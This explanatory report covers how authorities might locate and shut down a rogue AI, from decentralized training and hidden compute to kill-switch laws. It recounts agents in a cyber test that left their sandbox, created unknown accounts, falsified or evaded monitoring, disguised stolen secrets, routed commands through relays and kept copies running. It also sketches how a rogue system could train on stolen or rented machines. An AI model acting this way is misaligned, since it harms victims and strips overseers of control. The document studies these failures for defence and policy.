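0G Labs (2026) announced in a press release that it had trained a model larger than Covenant-72B, with 107 billion parameters, over 1 Gbit/s connections in July 2025, and that it was repeating the training in public. The company issued the release to dispute Covenant's record, and a parameter count does not show how much training a model received. The network that hosted Covenant-72B has since turned to a trillion-parameter run, according to a vendor's blog post, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), but an announcement is weak evidence that such a run will succeed.

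### How fast this is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. In December 2025, the largest decentralized run still used about 1,000 times less compute than training Grok 4 did. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years.

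Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably won't reach the frontier this decade, because organizers would have to find the machines. It bases this on two comparisons. The biggest volunteer computing project, the protein simulation network Folding@home, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 calculations per second. A hundred days at that rate gives about 2 × 10^25 calculations, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would buy a gigawatt site capable of 3 × 10^27.

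The 2026 results are consistent with that caution. If the 20-fold trend continued, the record would be near 10^25 calculations by the end of the year. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both fall within or below the range that Epoch AI recorded in December 2025. A larger run may be under way, but growth seems to have slowed, at least for finished models.

Training outside large data centers appears to be limited more by the supply of machines than by the connections between them. Epoch AI considers bandwidth manageable at frontier scale if developers combine existing techniques, though nobody has tested them all together.

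### One company with several sites

People use "decentralized training" for very different arrangements. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies linking their own sites from communities pooling machines over the internet.

Cloud companies are closest to training across separate sites at full scale. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 Gbit/s. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* gives the bandwidth needed for eight data centers as 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary methods. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

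This arrangement leaves data centers as easy to find as before, and the company can usually stop all of them itself, but cutting off one site no longer stops the run. If the 100 MW campus is one of eight equal sites in a decoupled run, shutting it down removes an eighth of the compute. The other seven sites each have a complete copy of the model, and the run continues without a restart. An authority would need a list of every participating site before it acted, and would preferably cut them all off at the same time. Network traffic might not reveal which sites are participating, because connections of a few gigabits per second are common between data centers.

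### Volunteers pooling their machines

Removing one volunteer does little to stop training. Covenant AI always kept slightly more active participants than it had places, so a replacement was ready whenever one left. Pluralis received join requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them.

The organizers are a better target. Pluralis issues every machine a signed credential that expires, and it can exclude a machine by not renewing the credential. It also saved the model to cloud storage every 500 steps. A court order to Pluralis or its storage provider could stop the run or at least cripple it. Covenant AI's participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare could presumably have closed the accounts, though the participants could have moved to another provider.

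Volunteer networks make intervening at data centers less effective for models below a certain size. Judging by Covenant-72B, that is currently the size of models from about 2023. Epoch AI likewise concludes that such networks weaken regulation that depends on training happening in large data centers.

### A hidden system on machines it does not own

None of the runs above was hidden or used stolen machines, and no hidden run has been publicly documented. One might have gone unnoticed, so the best evidence is indirect.

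Some of this evidence also applies to a rogue AI using stolen servers. Low-communication training methods do not depend on who owns the machines, and Pluralis-8B kept training while machines constantly joined and left. A rogue AI could probably continue training after a power cut shut down some of its servers.

Other conditions were much more favorable than a thief would have. Pluralis accepted only machines with at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a 200 Mbit/s connection, and it turned away any that the others could not reach through a firewall. The owners had installed the software themselves and left it running. A hidden system would have to find machines this good, which Air and colleagues expect to be scarce, keep control of them, and run them at full load for weeks without anyone noticing. Under the Covenant design, each server would upload about 130 GB and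 download 2.5 TB every day, which an owner who monitors network use would probably see.

A hidden system could also rent its machines. At the H100 prices that Air and colleagues give, renting 160 chips for 80 days would cost about $0.8–1.2 million, and the newer B200s would cost more. A successful criminal operation might afford this. But the resulting model would only match models from 2023, and anyone can now download the more capable Kimi K2.6 for free.

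A rogue system could also conceivably start an open project and pay volunteers who did not know who was behind it. This is conjecture, but Covenant's participants appear on the blockchain only under identifiers that can change owners, which suggests that such networks do not depend on people knowing each other.

The 1,000 scattered servers have about 50 times as many chips as were used at once to train Covenant-72B, but they would probably still need years to train a frontier model from scratch. For now, hidden machines therefore make shutting down data centers only slightly less effective at preventing such training.

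### Retraining a copied model

A system that has copied a good model can skip nearly all of this training. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples and needs a tiny fraction of the compute. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chat model with 14.8 billion tokens, just over 1% of the original training text. At six calculations per parameter per token, that comes to about 6 × 10^21 calculations. One eight-chip server could do it in about three weeks, and the rack in about a day, with no internet link between sites.

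Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones, is easier to spread over many places. Most of the work is running the model to produce attempts. The machines doing this send back only text, and they can use weights that are a few updates old. Prime Intellect used over 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from a published 32-billion-parameter model. Producing the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the weights.

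Distributing the new weights is the slow part. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes 17 minutes to download at 500 Mbit/s, and the 525 GB version of Kimi K2.6 would take over two hours. These delays are tolerable when machines can keep working with the older weights. However, INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that the logistics of distributed training work than that a rogue system would gain much from it, and Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

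Cutting power to large data centers would prevent little of this. An authority that monitors only for large training runs would also miss fine-tuning on a single server.

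## Finding the hardware and choosing the first response

An authority that wants to stop a rogue AI has to find out which machines the AI runs on and whether a milder measure than cutting their power would be enough. Some measures require a more precise location than others. A developer can stop its own model without knowing which rack holds it, but a utility needs a street address to cut the power.

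### Six steps, from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues put the possible responses in the order they would be tried, with grid disconnection last because it is the least precise and most costly. They name who would act at each step and how the step might fail. The reasons for trying a step early are inferred from the principle that cheap and precise measures come first.

| Step | Who acts | Why try it early | How it fails |
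|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | It interrupts nothing and supplies evidence for the later steps | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It is quick, reversible and affects one system | The agent holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
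| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | It stops every copy the developer runs and leaves other software alone | Copies already run on hardware the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | It works without the developer and can be limited to one rack | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | It needs no cooperation from the machine's owner | One missed path is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
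| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | It needs nobody on the site to cooperate | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent has compute in another country |

The order suits some of the three test targets better than others. On the rack, step 4 can be nearly as precise as step 3 because the colocation operator can open a single branch circuit. Against the scattered servers, steps 4 to 6 could each take a thousand separate actions, so an authority would gain most from whatever the developer and the cloud providers can still do in software.

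Agents have already behaved in ways that make the early steps harder. Colgan and colleagues report signs from testing that agents may be able to get around monitoring. Agents have also acquired and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

On their account, grid disconnection becomes relevant only when the earlier steps fail, which can happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to act. The system may have turned its own credentials and monitoring against its operators. Or the people in charge may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could cause any of these failures by persuading, deceiving or coercing people, so Colgan and colleagues expect an adversary to try to cause all four at once.

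### The fine-tuned agent on leased capacity

In their example of the cyber agent at a colocation site, which resembles the rack, each response fails in turn. Monitoring fails because the logs are falsified. Revoking credentials fails because the agent creates more of them over several weeks under the firm's verified billing relationship, and nobody has a complete list of its access. The developer cannot shut down the model because it has no control over the adapted agent.

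The colocation operator can still switch off the rack, and if it agrees to, that copy stops. Grid disconnection matters only if the operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of its own systems, and if cutting the network has also failed or would take too long. Even then, the utility would have to cut off the neighbours as well, and backup power could keep the rack running for hours. If private firms do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues expect the realistic route to be through the courts. In this case a court order would achieve more against the colocation operator, which controls the rack's breaker, than against the utility.

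All of this assumes the agent stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, because a power cut is unlikely to stop an agent that can move before an order takes effect. They add that some agents already seem able to move to almost any device. Air and colleagues' test agent made three hops between prepared machines in under three hours, and few courts could hear an application and issue an order in that time.

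### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher sorts responses by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 covers local measures, up to shutting down a single data center. Class 1 restricts infrastructure more widely, for example by shutting down cloud regions or cutting parts of a network. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

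Under this scheme, the rack and the campus both belong in Class 0, although the campus uses about 640 times as much power. Most of the Brown ladder also belongs there, as does grid disconnection if the utility cuts off only one site. The scattered servers would belong in Class 1. Gruetzemacher expects few cases in between, because a system that has spread beyond one data center has probably spread to many.

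The scheme also distinguishes accidents from adversaries. In an accident, AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise or fall into a pattern that nobody intended, and disconnecting them from each other ends the trouble. Gruetzemacher recommends handling accidents with circuit breakers, automatic cutoffs that an operator sets up in advance and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall steeply, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. If a breaker fails or someone tampers with it, it should leave the system disconnected.

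An adversarial AI adapts to whatever people do, so a quick reset would give it another chance. The response should instead escalate deliberately, with officials at progressively higher levels authorizing each step and keeping it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Escalation takes more preparation than circuit breakers, which companies can install now with little political difficulty, because it needs the kind of authorization that governments reserve for national security. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

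Timing matters most with a capable system that has only just escaped. Cutting off compute would work best during what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, a short period in which the system still depends on identifiable machines and has not built up spares. By contrast, a swarm of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and consumer devices is hard to eradicate.

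It is hard to know which case one is in. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework and argues that a response should still work when both are poor. This is plausible for a circuit breaker on one facility, where a mistaken cut does little harm, but less so for escalation, where an official has to choose between measures that suit different opponents.

### From harmful traffic to a rack

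An investigation usually starts with the victim's logs, which record the internet address behind each hostile connection. Public registries list which company holds that address. If the company is a cloud provider, its records show which customer account was using the address at the time of the connection. The exact time matters because providers reassign addresses and many machines can share one.

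An investigator can trace the account to a customer, a payment method and a virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. The provider's records show which physical server it placed the virtual machine on, and therefore which building and rack to look in. At a colocation site, the provider does not run the customer's machines, so the investigator relies on leases and records of which cable runs to which cabinet.

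| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Victim, carriers, cloud provider | Which address connected, when, and how much data moved | The address may belong to a relay |
| Billing and account records | Cloud provider, colocation operator | Who pays, since when, and for which machines | The agent may be using a genuine customer's account |
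| Placement records | Cloud provider | Which physical server ran a virtual machine | Virtual machines may last only minutes |
| Power readings | Data center operator | Which racks are working hard, and whether a cut took effect | Legitimate AI work looks the same |

Billing records would mislead an investigator in the Brown example, because the account belongs to a real firm that pays its bills. Power readings would show that the firm's rack was busy, as expected of a firm selling AI services.

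Relays are the most serious problem for anyone who wants to cut off hardware, because an agent's model runs on AI chips in one place while its commands may run on another computer. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they ran their commands largely from a container (an isolated software environment) that they had taken over from a customer of Modal, a cloud company. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents never set up their own server and instead passed instructions through public services, including text-sharing sites and more than a hundred single-use web addresses.

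An investigator tracing the traffic back from Hugging Face would therefore have arrived at Modal, where switching off the container would have removed a relay but left the model running at OpenAI. The container's label was also misleading, since an unknown third party had set up the container and named it after a security benchmark called CyberGym. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face was still correcting its account of outside parties' roles on 30 July.

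The volume of activity was another obstacle. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, and the ones that worked were scattered among thousands of failures. The agents had also disguised the data they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered once they had worked out the key. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

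### The Hugging Face intrusion, step by step

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some agents could not solve their tasks and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

The times below are in UTC and come mostly from OpenAI's technical report. The times of the first and last recorded actions come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

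| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious scanning; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that there is no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that an intruder has administrator access to its software package server, and takes the server offline |
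| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server discloses internal data to the agents |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
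| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and make the connection |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports the model family shut down and locks down its weights |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more copy that it had missed |

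By Hugging Face's count, the campaign lasted about four and a half days, including roughly two and a half inside its production systems. The detection date is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would mean detection on about 11 July. Hugging Face's notice of Thursday 16 July says "earlier this week", which points to 13 July. According to noze, several security tools produced warnings but nobody had combined them, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

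OpenAI had three chances to act before data was taken from the first Hugging Face server. In late May and on 27 June its staff saw what the agents were doing, so concealment was not the main reason that monitoring failed. On 5 July they shut down the package server and removed shared credentials, but the managers in charge of the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. The agents were back on the internet less than a day after testing resumed.

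Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by cutting the agents' network access, revoking the stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. This corresponds to step 2 of the Brown ladder, although the ladder assigns that step to developers and cloud providers, not to the victim. The response protected Hugging Face but left the agents running. They attacked OpenAI's internal network again from 13 to 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

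OpenAI stopped the first runs 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert, and took full control of an underlying machine. OpenAI then blocked the test altogether, removed administrator accounts the agents had created, and stopped all training and inference for the main model by 25 July. These were steps 2 and 3.

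Nobody used steps 4 to 6. OpenAI could still stop its own software, so nobody needed to work out which racks were running the model, and the incident provides little evidence about how long that would take. It does show that a developer can lose track of copies on machines it controls. OpenAI found the last copy, which it described as a low-traffic version of the model, ten days after the alert.

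The companies identified the attacker almost by accident. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, which is how OpenAI learned it was responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account, which confirmed the match.

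### Automatic shutdown at OpenAI

OpenAI has since connected an alarm system to its monitors, which are AI models that read other models' written reasoning and actions as they work. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building software that would end a test if nobody answers the page, and tools to halt every run of a given kind across the company. It says it ultimately wants shutdown to be fully autonomous in severe cases.

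If those targets hold, a pause would come about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took just under 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters of machines. On 27 June the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, but under the rule they would now have to show that it was safe to continue. This is close to the circuit breaker that Gruetzemacher recommends for a single facility, which also favors disconnecting when in doubt.

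OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI also says it used what it learned from that July attack to make the monitors better at catching this type of behavior, so the attack is an easy test for them. They might miss a new kind of misbehavior.

The agents also fit both of Gruetzemacher's categories. Their behavior resembled an accident because they had no plan to escape human control, were mostly trying to pass a test, and coordinated without anyone designing them to. But they also found a new way out after OpenAI closed the old one, as an adversary would. Restarting the tests on 7 July was a mistake, since a quick reset suits accidents but not adversaries. An automatic shutdown avoids that mistake only if somebody also decides when the system may start again.

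OpenAI's arrangements cover its own training and tests and, for its most capable models, other work in which the model uses tools. A developer could not apply such arrangements to the leased rack in the Brown example, where it controls neither the software nor the machines. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* adds that even a kill switch depends on being able to see what the agent is doing.

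### Deciding who is behind an attack

A crisis exercise at RAND suggested that the choice of response can also depend on who is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and had to recommend a response.

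Participants favored very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. For instance, retaliating against a foreign government could ruin the cooperation needed to shut down servers on its territory if the real culprit was an AI. Participants therefore considered it very important to identify the attacker quickly. Many also thought that current capabilities were inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had spread as widely as the scenario supposed. They prioritized faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before a crisis.

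Smith and colleagues present these results as an initial view, and four role-playing sessions cannot show how real officials would behave. But the July intrusion raised the same problem on a smaller scale. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not who was running the agent, which model it used, or whether that model was open-weight or a commercial one with its protections bypassed. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but for four more days anyone who wanted the model shut down would not have known which developer to call.

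Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. The developer was American, and the matter ended with one company telling another. The attack itself could have been identical in both cases, down to the hijacked container at Modal, so an official looking only at the traffic would have had little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

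## Who may order a shutdown

OpenAI stopped its own agents in July 2026, so no official had to order it to. If a developer refused to stop its agents, or no longer controlled the machines running them, an official would need legal power over whoever did control those machines. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials have no such power that works fast enough.

According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), the obstacle to cutting a data center's power is mainly legal. Electricity rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer, and their drafters did not foresee a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away. State rules typically let a utility disconnect a customer after a notice period if it has not paid, or immediately if its wiring is dangerous. A data center hosting a rogue AI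 may meet neither condition.

### The route through the courts

Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic route but expect it to take time. In principle, American courts can move fast. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. Courts have also let the government shut down harmful software. In 2011 a federal court in Connecticut allowed the Justice Department to replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and to send those computers a command to stop the malware.

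A rogue AI would be a harder case. The government would have to show what the system was doing and where, and in the Brown report's cyber agent example the firm's own logs contain no sign of anything wrong. The government would also have to name somebody in the order, and the colocation operator in that example has broken no law. Courts can make bystanders help, and in 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. But complying cost the telephone company very little, whereas switching off a paying customer could cost an operator a great deal, and an operator that objected could appeal.

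To shut down an AI running in a single rack or on one campus, the government would need one order against one operator. An AI spread across scattered servers might require orders against hundreds of owners, some of them outside the court's jurisdiction.

### Emergency powers over electricity and communications

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the best-known federal emergency power over the grid, exists to keep electricity flowing. It lets the energy secretary order companies to connect their facilities temporarily and to generate, deliver or transmit electricity. E&E News' *DOE plays out worst-case scenarios for US grid* explains that Congress wrote the provision for wartime and that it gives the president broad leeway to keep coal and gas plants running past their planned closures. The section defines an emergency loosely, including "other causes" besides war and shortage, but its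 remedies all concern supplying power. A lawyer might argue that an order to deliver electricity elsewhere could cut off one site, but this would be a novel reading.

Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, fits better when an AI threatens the grid. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order grid companies to take emergency measures for 15 days at a time, without notice if necessary. The emergency must involve a threat to the grid, such as a malicious act carried out electronically. An attack on power companies might qualify, but an attack on hospitals or banks would not. No court has decided whether a program's own act can be "malicious".

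Section 706 of the Communications Act places a similar limit on the president's emergency powers over communications. The president may close radio stations in any national emergency, but the power to close wire facilities, which would matter for a data center's cables, requires a proclamation that war exists or is threatened.

Britain has a broader reserve power in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy, communications or health services. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, but they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Ministers could probably use them to order a data center disconnected. No government has used this part of the Act, so nobody knows how quickly it would work against a company that resisted.

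### Rules for disconnecting large loads

Utilities and grid operators have growing powers to cut electricity to data centers, but these are meant for power shortages. Texas went furthest with Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law on customers that draw 75 MW or more. It requires those that connect after the end of 2025 to have equipment that lets their utility cut them off when the grid has to shed load. The rule would cover the 100 MW campus if it were in Texas and connected after 2025, but the rack and the scattered servers are far too small.

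The question has been contentious elsewhere. In 2025 PJM, which runs the grid for nearly 70 million people from Kentucky to New Jersey, considered a plan to cut power to data centers when the grid was strained. The Independent's *East coast could soon get rolling blackouts during summer* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google opposed it as unfair to data centers and proposed voluntary arrangements instead. PJM's members then voted, but no proposal won enough support, according to Heatmap's *PJM Warned Against Adding New Data Centers*.

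A contract can settle in advance who may cut a data centre's power, even if a grid's members cannot agree on this. Under a 25-year agreement that the state regulator approved in August 2026, Georgia Power may reduce supply to a planned OpenAI campus by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high. *OpenAI hledá využití pro kontroverzní datacentra, chce z nich dělat ochránce domácností*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, puts the campus's full demand at about 3,200 MW. The utility could therefore cut less than a third of the campus's supply, leaving about 2,200 MW, enough for 22 campuses of 100 MW. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities write a similar right into their energy approvals to protect residents' supply in emergencies such as heatwaves.

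None of these arrangements would let an official cut off a data center because of what its computers were doing. They are meant to reduce demand on a grid that is short of power, and a customer can do that by switching to its own generators while its chips keep running.

A breaker that a Texas utility installs to shed load during power shortages would also work to cut power to a rogue AI. The shortage rules may therefore provide much of the hardware for such a shutdown, even though they do not authorize one.

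### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The US government has already used export law to get a company to take AI models offline. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, its two most powerful models. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, writes that the government had concluded the models' guardrails could not prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that the department kept the models from the public "for a time".

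The order worked because Anthropic operated the models and obeyed, so officials did not have to find the server racks, apply to a court or call a utility. The government compelled step 3 of the Brown ladder of responses, in which the developer shuts down its own model. It was concerned about what people might do with the models, which had not gone rogue.

Export law would be a poor tool against a rogue AI. It governs the supply of goods and technology to foreigners, so it does not obviously apply to a model that a company is only testing in-house, as OpenAI was in July. Lieu calls it "a blunt trade instrument" that offered no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown "felt around the world". He was arguing for his own bill, but his description of the gap seems fair.

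### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced that bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Its two main provisions would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order developers to do so.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require the company to carry out a shutdown order itself, without giving officials access to developers' servers or a switch of their own. The bill would create nothing like the "little gear" that, according to Axios, President Trump has spoken of using to stop robots. The company might have to block suspicious accounts, disable one capability, reduce the system's computing power, move users to an earlier version or turn the model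 off completely. The measure would have to be proportionate to the danger.

The secretary could issue an order after a "covered incident" and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Some triggers are behaviors, such as sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding actions from monitors or gaining unauthorized access to the model's own weights. Others are harms from conduct that nobody intended, either at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage. The behavioral triggers don't require harm, so the secretary could in theory act before any occurred.

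The bill's coverage is much narrower than its triggers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if the computing used to train it would cost more than $100 million, its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and the operator offers it to outsiders. The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or other structured testing.

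The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, because the attack began in a structured test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that breaking into another company's servers was no longer part of the test. The bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident. If that period had started with OpenAI's alert on 19 July, the report would have been due on 3 August, five days after OpenAI shut down the last copy.

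Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its system ($500 million ÷ 365), so it would lose more by paying either fine than by switching the system off. A company that earns $20 billion a year, or $55 million a day, could lose less by refusing an order and paying the fine than by obeying.

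On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which a member would have to reintroduce it. The bill may have better prospects in the next Congress, because Democrats will control the House and elected Lieu as their caucus chair on 18 November. A rival frontier AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers audits, transparency and incident reporting, and its sponsors have yet to settle how far it should override state laws. Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace weaker state ones but would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter ones.

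### The British amendments

British proposals focus on the data center rather than the developer. In spring 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the Secretary of State shut down a data center or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. The bill updates Britain's rules on protecting essential services from cyberattack. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs, including two Conservatives, supported the amendment and that the government had not endorsed it.

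| | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Sobel's amendment (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed loss-of-control behavior, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State |
| Who must prepare | Developers of the largest commercial systems | Data center operators |
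| Preparation | Ability to throttle, suspend or shut down the model | Shutdown equipment on site and regular emergency exercises |
| Timing | Company acts as soon as practicable | Government gives as much notice as possible |
| Challenge | Company asks Homeland Security for a review | Operator goes to the High Court |
| Afterward | Company preserves weights and records and confirms that it has complied | Site adds safeguards and monitoring before it restarts |

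Sobel's trigger is vaguer, which would help an official facing an unforeseen situation but also make the power easier to misuse. The notice and the right to challenge protect an operator that has done nothing wrong, but they could be dangerous against an adversarial system, because an AI that reads its operator's email would learn about the shutdown in time to copy itself elsewhere.

The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones took up the idea in the House of Lords in September. The power would be a last resort. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, it would be a "democratically accountable" way to halt a runaway system. Sobel also planned a separate AI Security Bill that would halt development of superintelligent AI in Britain.

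On 19 October the government proposed a milder amendment of its own, meant to help it find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Details will follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, describes a new government clause with much greater reach, which would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A power to inspect a foreign company would not include a power to stop its model, and a British shutdown switch would not reach a model hosted abroad.

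The bill was still before the Lords in October. The government had added 64 amendments, but ministers had not adopted a shutdown power. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that Lord Tarassenko, citing the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and that the government rejected proposals for a single cyber regulator.

### Objections and replies

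Critics doubt that a government order would stop an emergency in progress. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He also said the Hugging Face agents had done what they were told and found security flaws along the way. This is only partly right, because OpenAI had directed the agents to exploit flaws but had also confined them to a sandbox, which they left.

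Thierer thinks the government is "far more likely" to use the power wrongly. An official might order a shutdown by mistake, or to punish a company the administration dislikes. Lieu can point to the June directive as evidence that the government can already take a model offline under less explicit rules. The Kill Switch Act at least defines the triggers and requires a proportionate response. Its safeguards against abuse are still weak, because the secretary must consult other officials but does not need their consent, and the company's request for review goes to the department that issued the order. Britain's High Court would be a more independent check.

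A mistaken shutdown would also affect customers in other countries. In a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells alternatives to American online services, 74% of respondents worried about losing access to their services. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, says in ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that dependence on American technology already gives foreign powers an effective kill switch over Britain. Boost supports the Lords proposal, and both he and Proton would gain if customers left American providers. Still, the June directive gives some reason for the worry.

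The effect on investment and innovation is harder to judge. Thierer expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to exceed it. Reason compares the bill with the years of approvals and paperwork that it blames for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. That comparison exaggerates the burden, because drone operators needed permission before they could fly, while under the bill a few large companies would have to keep an ability they mostly need anyway. The bill also exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. Moran replies that AI should keep advancing and that people should keep the ability to control it.

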